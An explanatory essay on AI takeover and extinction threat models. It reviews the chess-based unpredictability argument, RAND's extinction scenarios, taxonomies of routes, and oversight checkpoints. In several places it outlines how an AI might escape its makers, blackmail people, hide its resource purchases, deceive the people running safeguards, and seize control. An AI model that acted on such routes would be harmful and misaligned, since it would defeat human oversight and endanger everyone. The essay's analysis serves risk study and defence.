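Yudkowsky and Soares think people can be confident that they would lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how much waste heat would make Earth unlivable. But an AI could build enough industry to produce that heat only after getting past the people who would try to stop it, and how it would do that is much harder to predict.

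### The argument from chess

Their usual example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, they say they couldn't predict its moves in a match against them but could easily predict that it would win. Anyone who could always predict Stockfish's moves could play just as well by copying them, so anyone who plays worse must sometimes fail to predict them.

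Chess ratings show how safe it is to predict the winner. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at about 3,700 and the human record at 2,882. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points below an opponent scores an average of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. With a gap of 818 points, the human would average less than one point per hundred games. This estimate is rough because humans and programs earn their ratings against different opponents. Stockfish also doesn't have to be perfect to win. The same post describes positions it misjudges, including one where its recommended line led only to a draw.

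The winner is much harder to predict when the gap in skill is small. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, as the lecture notes *Chess and Informatics* record, and it had lost to him the year before. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves or be sure of the result. Being unable to predict an opponent's moves is therefore not enough reason to expect defeat unless one also knows that the opponent is much stronger.

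### From Vinge to Yudkowsky

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes his account. After writing "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence, he wanted to write about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't invent a plan that is beyond the author's own ability, even for a character the story calls brilliant.

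By 1993 Vinge was applying the same idea to history. He wrote that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate from current technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the world to pass beyond human understanding once machines were smarter than people.

Yudkowsky's more modest view, called Vingean uncertainty, is that people can't predict a more capable agent's actions but can predict that it will reach its goal. Arbital explicitly rejects the claim that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, Yudkowsky compares the situation to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive.

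Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the rule behind this to domains too complicated for perfect play. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where anybody can learn the best move in every position and no machine could do better. The rule also assumes that people predict without help from a machine. One reader objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That's true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a minute, a person would need about 68,000 years to work through three minutes of its calculations.

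### Why an outcome can be more certain than any path to it

Suppose an AI could defeat humanity by any of n separate routes, and that only one of them will actually happen. The chance that it wins is the sum of the chances of the routes:

P(win) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(route n)

If an AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, split equally among a thousand possible routes, each route has a 0.09 percent chance. A prediction of any particular route would almost certainly be wrong, even though the AI would probably win. The general claim that the AI would win can therefore be sound even if every detailed story of how it would win sounds unlikely.

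But the sum shows only that the two beliefs are consistent. It gives no reason to think the total is 90 percent instead of 9. Someone who can't list the routes can't add up their probabilities, so their confidence in the total must have another basis.

Arbital compares the chess computer Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you give every legal move a probability. RandomBlue then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. On any given turn you expect the same moves from both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should become more worried, because it has probably found something you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you can relax, because the move is probably just bad. Your expectations differ because you know that Deep Blue chooses its moves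 to help it win.

This reasoning predicts only that an agent will reach its goal. Yudkowsky knows that his friend's car will reach the airport, but not whether it will pass a particular bakery on the way. The reasoning would therefore predict extinction if an AI wanted everyone dead. But Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect extinction to be a side effect, so they also have to show that nearly every way an AI might reach its goals would kill everyone. Their arguments about sunlight, waste heat and open-ended goals have to show this, because the chess argument can't. The chess argument applies more directly to takeover, since an AI with almost any large ambition would have reason to stop people from interfering.

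### The book's case that humans would lose

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) makes the argument for a general audience by dividing predictions into hard calls and easy calls. Adler, reviewing the book, explains the difference with an ice cube in a cup of water. Anybody can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict how each molecule will move. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to predict how a superintelligence would kill people but easy to predict that it would.

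They do describe some of the means an AI might use. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect it to begin by paying, persuading or blackmailing people to act for it. It could also break into the computers that run critical infrastructure, and later control robots. They mention Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money to rent a server. This shows that an AI can attract money, though only because people chose to send the money.

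They argue that even an AI about as clever as a "moderately genius human" would win. It could copy itself almost at once, whereas a human takes about twenty years to grow up, and the copies would never need rest. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* estimates that superintelligences running on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans. At that speed, an AI could do about 190 years of human thinking in a week.

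The book uses the gun as its example of an unfamiliar weapon. Aztecs who saw a Spanish ship arrive could have compared the number of soldiers on board with their own and felt safe. A warning that the strangers might have sticks that killed anyone they were pointed at would have sounded like magic, because the Aztecs did not know the chemistry of gunpowder. The example shows well how a real weapon can seem absurd to people who lack the science behind it. It is less useful for explaining why the Aztecs lost, because the Spanish had few guns and their victory in 1521 owed more to smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. The Aztecs could not have foreseen the disease, but they knew they had hostile neighbours.

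The second part of the book tells a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its makers' control, spreads an engineered virus that gives people cancer, and becomes more powerful as the weakened survivors come to depend on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the story isn't a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may be plausible, but the whole path is very unlikely because every choice would have to be right. If a story depends on twenty choices, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 1 percent.

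They still wrote the story because some people find the danger more real when they can picture one way it might happen. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that they set it as early as possible because a later setting would need more invented technology. They think the real future would sound stranger than their story, much as social media would have sounded strange to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio.

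They say that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one. But a hundred stories with the same ending would be good evidence only if the writers hadn't chosen the ending beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write their own, and say that the optimistic stories they have seen tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Their critics disagree about what is realistic, so writing more stories can't settle the matter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

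### Three kinds of ignorance

People who say that humans couldn't foresee how an AI would kill them may mean any of three things.

People who hold this view may mean that humans know the available methods but not which one the AI will choose. A government might know that an AI could bribe officials, shut down power grids or release a virus, and still not know which to expect. Chess is similar, since even a beginner can list every legal move without knowing which one the opponent will play.

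People who hold this view may mean a technology that known science allows but nobody has built. Yudkowsky and Soares use living things as a guide to what is possible. A tree is a factory that makes wood largely out of air and can produce more trees, so machines that copy themselves from common materials must be physically possible. People can foresee such machines in outline without knowing how to make one or how long it would take.

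Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests a way to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop a technology. Researchers could imagine a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, instead of trying to imagine a superintelligence. If those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This method can show that a superintelligence could do something, but it can't rule anything out, because a smarter AI might find an approach that the expert-level AIs would miss.

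Or they may mean that the weapon would depend on science nobody has discovered. In Yudkowsky's example, someone in the eleventh century who built an air conditioner from modern plans would be surprised when cold air came out, because nobody then knew that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands. Arbital uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for an agent that can use facts people don't know to make plans they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, even though they were the same species.

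Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody can name the exact route to extinction requires only that people not know which of the known means an AI would choose. Many of their critics could accept that. But people who know all the means can try to guard against each one, and they may succeed if there aren't too many. The claim that any list would leave out the means the AI used is stronger, and it holds only if there are technologies that people haven't thought of or have wrongly dismissed as impractical. These need not involve new physics, and the engineered virus in the story of Sable doesn't. Undiscovered science would give an AI still more options, but this possibility is the hardest to assess because nobody can examine that science yet.

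### What Yampolskiy proved

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns Vinge's point into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

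Yampolskiy's proof is compatible with people predicting most of a superintelligent AI's decisions. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that people could do better than random guessing. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites his paper under a later title, which refers to predicting "All Actions". Someone who predicted 99 of 100 decisions would not contradict the proof. The missed decision might be the one that killed them, but the proof doesn't show that it would be.

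The proof also assumes that anyone who can predict a mind's decisions must be as smart as that mind. But someone who ran an exact copy of the AI on the same inputs might predict its next decision without understanding the AI. This would be difficult in practice because they would need to know everything the AI was about to see.

The proof also doesn't stop people from predicting what an AI can't do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows the program won't reach out and knock over the board. A superintelligence would have far more options, but it would still have limits. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that a superintelligence very likely wouldn't overturn known physical laws. It would have to obey the conservation of energy, so it would need equipment to collect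 energy from the Sun or some other source.

People can also predict broad methods. Yampolskiy himself told Gizmodo that we might predict a superintelligence's hostile actions by asking what a smart human would do to take over the world, such as making money from stocks or poker and using it to pay people. There is a parallel in physics research that Yampolskiy cites. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied processes that nobody can predict in full detail without running them step by step, and found that some are still predictable on a larger scale.

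If people can predict what resources an AI would need, they can watch for early signs that it is acquiring them. Acquiring money, advanced chips and electricity leaves records. An AI might anticipate this and hide its purchases, or it might get everything openly by doing useful work. A lack of warning signs would therefore be weak evidence of safety, but Yampolskiy's proof does not imply that an AI could hide every sign.

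### How the world differs from a chessboard

The main objection to the chess argument is that chess is unusually favourable to intelligence. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* notes that both chess players can see the whole board, know all the rules and start with equal forces. An AI trying to take over would have incomplete information and start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Manhattan Project physicists and Bletchley Park codebreakers helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman remained in charge because the scientists needed the state's resources to use their ideas. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the related objection that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of intelligence merges understanding the world with acting on it.

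Reviewers disagree sharply about this part of the book. According to Understanding AI, the weakest step is the claim that a superintelligence would become powerful enough to kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the same claim the strongest, at least for an AI that can do anything any human has ever done and carry out long-term plans.

Luck and hidden information make the winner less certain, but they don't make a stronger player's moves easier to predict. An excellent poker player loses many hands to a poor one and comes out ahead only over a long session. An AI that could fail unnoticed and try again would be like the excellent player in a long session. If people would notice its first failure and shut it down, it might get only one attempt, and its chance of winning could be well below Stockfish's against a human.

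Some things would be hard for any mind to predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* gives the example of weather forecasts, which become useless after about ten days because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. An AI could choose plans that don't depend on such forecasts, but that would leave it fewer options.

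The need for experiments is probably a bigger obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would take less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI finds this hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. It argues that living things are so complex that even a superintelligence would have to test its designs, which is slow.

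Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that experiments would slow an AI down, but by less than people expect. Einstein, for example, worked out relativity from very little data. When failure is expensive, as with satellites, engineers can also choose designs that don't rely too much on any one theory being right.

Thinking faster wouldn't be enough. Suppose a project takes human scientists ten months, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in a little over twenty minutes but still wait five months for the cells. To finish in a week, it would have to run its experiments in parallel, find quicker ones or need far fewer of them. Einstein's success makes needing far fewer experiments more believable in physics, where a few laws explain a great deal.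 Biology is full of evolutionary accidents that an AI would have to learn about one at a time, although it could learn about many of them from published experiments.

Slow experiments would also give people more chance to notice them. An AI that needed five months in a laboratory would need equipment, supplies and somebody or something to handle them. People who discovered the laboratory might not understand the weapon, but they could still shut the laboratory down.

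Understanding AI also points out that a person playing the chess program Stockfish can avoid a humiliating defeat by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. Similarly, people could ask other AIs for help against a hostile one. It expects rival companies to release AIs of similar ability within months of one another, so the hostile AI would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best AI. That would greatly improve people's chances if the adviser was on their side. But unlike a copy of Stockfish, which helps whoever runs it, the adviser might also be misaligned, and people would have trouble spotting bad advice about a plan they couldn't have thought of themselves.

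## The view that routes to extinction can be listed and tested

An AI that killed everyone would have to do it by some physical means. People who study wars, epidemics and industrial accidents examine such means by naming a possible route to extinction, working out what each step requires, and asking whether an AI could meet those requirements and whether anyone would notice. They don't have to guess an AI's moves, because even a very clever AI couldn't use a route that physics or geography rules out.

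Some people who fear extinction admit they find it hard to give this kind of detail. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

### RAND's three routes

RAND, an American research organisation, tried the method in 2025. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. He explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) that their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and that they looked for scenarios that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse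 of society as extinction.

They chose nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately overheating the planet.

| Route | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Too few warheads to kill everyone |
| Pathogens | Extinction not ruled out | Isolated communities |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear | Hiding production on a huge scale |

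The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer's team would expect survivors, because the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team also doubted that an AI could launch them. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND thought present safeguards would prevent it, but that this could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions.

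Other experts are less reassuring about nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that a commission of the medical journal The Lancet listed 17 global threats in October 2026 and said two of them, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, had "extinction potential". The commission stressed that famine would spread far beyond the fighting. That explains how people far from any explosion would die, but not why no one would have enough to eat.

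If a pathogen infects a share r of a population N and kills a share f of those it infects, N(1 − rf) people survive. With N at 8.2 billion, a disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99 percent would leave 820,000 people, far more than the few thousand who Vermeer says could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed everyone it infected but failed to infect one person in a thousand would leave 8.2 million. RAND thought somebody could probably design pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, so the difficulty is infecting communities that would isolate themselves as soon as they heard of the outbreak. The AI would have to find the people in those communities and kill them some other way.

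A few thousand survivors would be enough to prevent extinction only if they could find one another. If 8,200 people were spread evenly over the world's land, there would be one person for about every 18,000 square kilometres.

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer's team thought some people could survive faster warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere for humans to live. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although Vermeer's team couldn't see how an AI would be instrumental in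 it.

A past case gives some evidence about whether anyone would notice. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer and that governments had agreed to stop producing, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The RAND scenario involves more than ten thousand times that amount. But air monitoring finds a gas only after somebody releases it, and in this case the discovery took several years, so any earlier warning would have to come from the factories.

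RAND also acknowledged that testing routes one at a time can mislead. An attacker might use several together, so that one killed the people another had missed. The survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Counting each route alone, three routes make seven possible combinations and ten make 1,023.

### What an AI would need

RAND identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

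- The objective of causing it.
- Control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
- The ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. His team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident.

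RAND's conclusion that extinction requires intent is probably right for the three routes it chose, but it doesn't address the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares mainly expect. Machines whose waste heat made Earth unlivable could cause extinction without aiming for it. RAND reached its conclusion partly because the routes it chose were two kinds of weapon and an act of sabotage.

An AI would also not always need secrecy to cause extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argued in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany's bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then kill everyone else openly and at its own pace.

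The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb their other cities. An AI would need comparable force or a substitute for it. But RAND in effect tested whether an AI could exterminate people who were still free to resist, and an AI that took over before trying to exterminate people would already have removed much of that resistance.

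One commenter defended RAND. He granted that nobody can reason as a superhuman mind would, but argued that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and suggested that critics begin by naming a strategy RAND had missed. The reply was that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in genocides. This is a fair answer, but it also partly supports RAND's method, because this route requires control over human institutions, and people can examine that requirement.

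### Sorting the routes by intention

RAND's list might be missing routes. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, offer one that they say is exhaustive. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Jacob Tsimerman a mathematician at Toronto, and they wrote it for people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, and they tell one story for each answer:

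- Nobody. Robots gain legal rights and take over the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve.
- States. Automated border defences answer each violation with a deeper one until the fighting becomes a world war.
- Institutions. A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its own staff, hoping to bargain with it.
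- Individuals. People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in realistic simulations until it works.
- AI. Two AI systems win a war with the help of human allies, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then use living things, humans included, as material and fuel.

The categories are complete because either somebody meant to kill or nobody did. If somebody did, it was an AI or a human, and humans act alone, through an institution or through a state. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches. Critch and Tsimerman also borrow a rule from murder law that a person who means to kill one victim and kills others is still a murderer. The border war therefore counts as intentional even though no government wanted everyone dead.

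The five categories sort extinctions by intention, whatever the cause of death. A pathogen could appear in any of them, including the first if it escaped by accident. A medieval scholar who had never heard of viruses or uranium could have sorted every possible massacre by intention just as completely. The story about individuals doesn't name a weapon at all. Critch and Tsimerman's list is exhaustive in the intentions it covers, but it doesn't cover every physical route to extinction.

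Their scope also differs from RAND's. An event that left 820,000 people alive would be an omnicide but not an extinction. They also leave out extinction through infertility, in which births stop but nobody is killed.

The taxonomy is more useful for deciding who or what has to be stopped. For example, checks on customers might catch a lone attacker but would not keep an economy from gradually ceasing to grow food.

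### Following a route step by step

Engineers who study accidents trace how a fault gets past each safeguard. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a loose version of this to three outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, and permanent disempowerment. For routes that pass through a catastrophe, they give this sequence:

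In one possible route to extinction, AI creates a hazard that has serious effects in the world, and those effects spread widely. Attempts to intervene fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. People then fail to preserve enough or to recover, which makes the outcome permanent.

Each link in a proposed causal chain to extinction needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI could crash the world's banks supports the early links but none of the later ones. An argument that humans would go extinct also has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to adapt. Disempowerment needs a separate chain, because people could gradually hand over decisions to AI, without any disaster, until they had no realistic way to take them back.

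Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and a made-up example shows why it would be hard to calculate one. Suppose a fault can cause extinction only if five safeguards all fail, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If they fail independently, all five fail once in 100,000 cases. Now add a 1 percent chance that a single cause defeats all of them, such as an AI that deceives the people running every safeguard. The total rises to just over 1 percent, about a thousand times as much. Such shared weaknesses are the main worry with a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against concluding much about overall risk from blocking one route until someone has checked for alternative routes and shared weaknesses.

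Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps routes in more detail but ends them at catastrophe rather than extinction. Chin covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For weapons, the hazard is an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so a pathway can be complete while billions of people are still alive.

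Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from an AI's competence or its failure, and whether one system or several interacting systems cause it. Six dimensions have two settings and one has three, which makes 192 combinations (2⁶ × 3). Many of these may describe nothing real, but a researcher could search them for dangers that nobody has written about, which a plain list of six risks doesn't allow. As with Critch and Tsimerman's categories, though, a researcher who found an unexplored combination still wouldn't know what physical process would fit it.

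### Checkpoints on the way

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers used the method in a 2023 article in the magazine Noema to argue that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is very unlikely and that people would see it coming. They reject the idea that cleverer species naturally wipe out less clever ones. They say one species destroys another by competing with it for resources, by hunting or overconsuming it, or by changing its environment. They then ask what would have to happen before AI could do any of these things, and find three checkpoints at which people could step in.

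The most important checkpoint is full automation of the supply chain. AI depends on people to mine metals, ship them, run power plants, make chips and lay cables, so a superintelligence that understood its position would want to keep people alive. It could treat them as superfluous only once machines did all of this work. Another checkpoint is building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, which Richards and colleagues would oppose even if the AI in charge were stupid. The last is the growth of AI's infrastructure, since people have to build the data centers.

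They expected full automation to take a long time because robotics was advancing much more slowly than AI. But the danger might come before full automation. A RAND paper on robotics warns that a single software update could put millions of robots already in use under the control of a hostile AI. People could pass the checkpoint gradually, through years of purchases that each seemed harmless, and not realize it until the update came.

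People would also have to act on what they noticed. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about the robot economy, everyone can see each checkpoint being passed. Companies automate because it is profitable, courts grant robots rights, voters like the results, and by the time people protest they have no power left. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that an AI would manipulate people into building what it needed, and they propose treating this like online fraud, with training and better software. That is sensible for the systems of 2023, but it would be a weak defence against an AI more persuasive than any human has ever been.

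### How far numbers and distance protect people

The best reason to think extinction would be difficult is that people are so numerous and widespread. Over eight billion live in cities, in deserts, in mountain valleys and on remote islands, under different governments and on different diets. They also adapt, and a plan that killed all but one person in a thousand would still leave millions alive.

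Distance protects people only against some routes. Bombs, infections and soldiers have to reach each victim, so every remote community is another obstacle. A change to the air, the temperature or the sunlight reaches everyone at once, even on remote islands. This difference probably explains RAND's results better than anything about AI does. Scattered survivors were an obstacle to extinction by nuclear war or pathogens, but not by potent greenhouse gases. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of academic work on the subject, notes that some cataclysms in Earth's past might have wiped out humans had they happened today. An AI whose industry overheated the planet or blocked the Sun would, like the gases, affect people everywhere.

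### Requirements that many routes share

The method can also say something about routes that nobody has listed, if they share a requirement with the ones people know. Call the requirement R. Then

P(extinction) ≤ P(R is met) + P(extinction by a route that doesn't need R).

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that machines will be able to run without human upkeep by some date. The routes that need such machines then have a combined chance of at most 5 percent by that date, however many there are. This is the best answer to the argument that an AI could have countless unknown ways to win, provided that all of them depend on something people can see is missing.

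Upkeep is the most promising of RAND's four requirements for this purpose. An AI that kills people by accident doesn't need extinction as its objective, and one that has already taken over doesn't need secrecy. But most routes take time, and as people died, power stations and data centres would stop unless machines could repair them. In the pathogen scenario, according to RAND's report, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before the AI could finish killing everyone.

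People could measure progress towards this requirement without knowing what any AI was planning. They could track how long a power grid, a chip factory or a data centre would keep working if nobody came in, and which spare parts still require human labour. If those times lengthened from days to years, a large class of routes to extinction would be opening. Governments could also prepare without knowing an AI's plans. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines the emergency as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI, a definition that applies whatever harm the AI goes on to do.

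An AI could cause human extinction before it was able to maintain itself without people. Gases that last for centuries would go on heating the planet after the AI that released them had broken down. An AI might not care whether it outlived humanity, or might wrongly believe that it could. An AI that had taken over could also force people to maintain it while it built machines to replace them, though it would still need those machines before it killed the last workers. It is therefore useful to monitor whether AI still needs people to maintain it, but that need doesn't prove that people are safe.

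### What a list leaves out

Broad lists of routes to extinction are easy to complete but hard to test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry that people will use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Nearly every route fits one of these two categories, but "losing control" is too vague for anyone to check whether it would kill everyone, including people on remote islands. RAND could check its three routes because they were specific, but a list that specific could easily have missed a fourth.

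The way researchers choose routes makes this worse. RAND took threats commonly regarded as existential, and Chin took risks common in the literature. Agreement between such lists is weak evidence that they are complete, because their authors have read much of the same work. Jonathan Welburn, a RAND researcher, said in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) that AI would lead to many innovations "that we won't be able to imagine". Even a full list of the parts would leave out some of the ways they can interact. Chin cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small failures interact in ways no one foresaw, although each component seemed to be working as intended.

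Testing a list made by humans can therefore limit only the danger from routes humans have thought of. How much this matters depends on how much of the danger lies outside the list, and people tend to misjudge that share. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10 percent chance, with 4 percentage points from listed routes and 6 from unlisted ones. If tests showed that every listed route was impossible but revealed nothing about the others, her estimate would fall only to 0.06/0.96, or about 6 percent.

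Even that fall in risk depends on the AI not choosing among the routes. Preventing an accident removes the risk of that accident, but an AI determined to get people out of its way would look for an unlisted route if it found the listed ones closed.

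## What the extinctions of other species show

People who expect the deadliest route to human extinction to be missing from every list often point to the animals that humans have wiped out. This species analogy holds that humans would stand to superintelligence as other animals stand to humans. AI Impacts sets out the argument in three steps: humans prevail over other animals because they are more cognitively capable, so a new "species" with greater abilities would take control from humans, and AI will be that species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shortens it to "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", though he says the logic is far from airtight.

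Those steps lead to a loss of control, not to extinction. People who use the analogy to argue about extinction usually add that humans destroyed other species mostly without meaning to, and that those species could not have understood why. Both claims are about history, so they can be checked against real cases.

### Cases from the Ice Age to the present

The West African black rhino once lived across the savannas south of the Sahara. Traders sold rhino horn to makers of traditional Chinese medicines, who used it against fever, and to craftsmen in Yemen, who carved it into dagger handles. Yemeni demand surged in the 1970s, when men working in the Saudi oil industry could suddenly afford them. Mainly because of poaching, the number of black rhinos of all subspecies fell from about 65,000 in 1970 to under 2,500 by the mid-1990s. In 2006, surveyors found no West African black rhinos in Cameroon,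 their last refuge. The International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the subspecies extinct in 2011.

People killed rhinos for their horns, which were used in fever medicine in China and dagger handles in Yemen. A rhino could learn that people are dangerous, but not that they wanted its horn, because nothing in its life resembles those uses. Conservationists knew the motive, so they could use a defence that no rhino could have thought of. In 1989 they began sawing the horns off living rhinos in Namibia, which makes the animals much less worth shooting.

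By contrast, people hunted the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that may have numbered three billion or more, for food, as other predators long had, but their means were new. The birds nested in enormous colonies, so local predators such as hawks could eat only a small share of them. If local predators can take 100,000 birds in a season, they kill 1 percent of a colony of ten million but all of a colony of 100,000. This defence works only when predators are local. After the American Civil War, telegraph operators spread the news of each nesting, and professional hunters came by train and sent barrels of dead birds back to the cities. They probably killed well over a million at one nesting in Michigan in 1878. Wild passenger pigeons were gone soon after 1900, and the last captive one died in Cincinnati in 1914.

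All three orangutan species are critically endangered. Science News' *1 million species are under threat* notes that palm oil plantations have replaced once-intact forest in Southeast Asia. The oil goes into biscuits, soap and fuel. Researchers led by Maria Voigt estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans since 1999. Many disappeared from forest that was still standing, so hunting must have killed a large number too. The people who buy palm oil products don't want any orangutan dead, and an orangutan that sees a bulldozer can't know why people are clearing the forest.

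Chimpanzees are a harder case for the analogy because they understand part of what is happening to them. The western subspecies declined by about 80 percent between 1990 and 2014 as farmers, miners and loggers took its forests and hunters followed the logging roads. Chimpanzees have no use for timber, but they do kill neighbouring chimpanzees and take over their land, so they know what it is to lose territory to a stronger group. At Bossou in Guinea, researchers have watched them disarm hunters' snares, but chimpanzees can't stop a logging company.

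Humans hunted large Ice Age mammals, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, for meat, as other predators did. Their thrown spears were new to these animals, but only moderately strange. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. Researchers dispute how many of the earlier extinctions humans caused. According to *Intergenerational justice, the impending sixth mass extinction, reproduction and advanced biotechnologies*, the largest animals of Australia, the Americas and many islands mostly died out as people settled there, but hunting and migration do not fully explain the losses.

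Even the hunters may not have known they were driving a species to extinction. Suppose they reduced a population of a million by 1 percent a year. It would take about 900 years to fall to a hundred. Over a forty-year career, a hunter would see game become about a third scarcer, which is easy to blame on bad luck.

The birds of Hawaii are a good example of extinction that nobody intended or understood. Polynesian settlers and the rats that came with them had already wiped out many species when a ship brought mosquitoes to Maui in 1826. Imported birds later brought malaria, which the mosquitoes spread to native honeycreepers that had almost no resistance to it. The sailors could not have explained the danger, because nobody had proved that mosquitoes transmit malaria until Ronald Ross did so in 1898, in experiments on birds in India. Hawaii has now lost 70 percent of its land birds, according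 to CREAF (2026), a Catalan ecological research centre.

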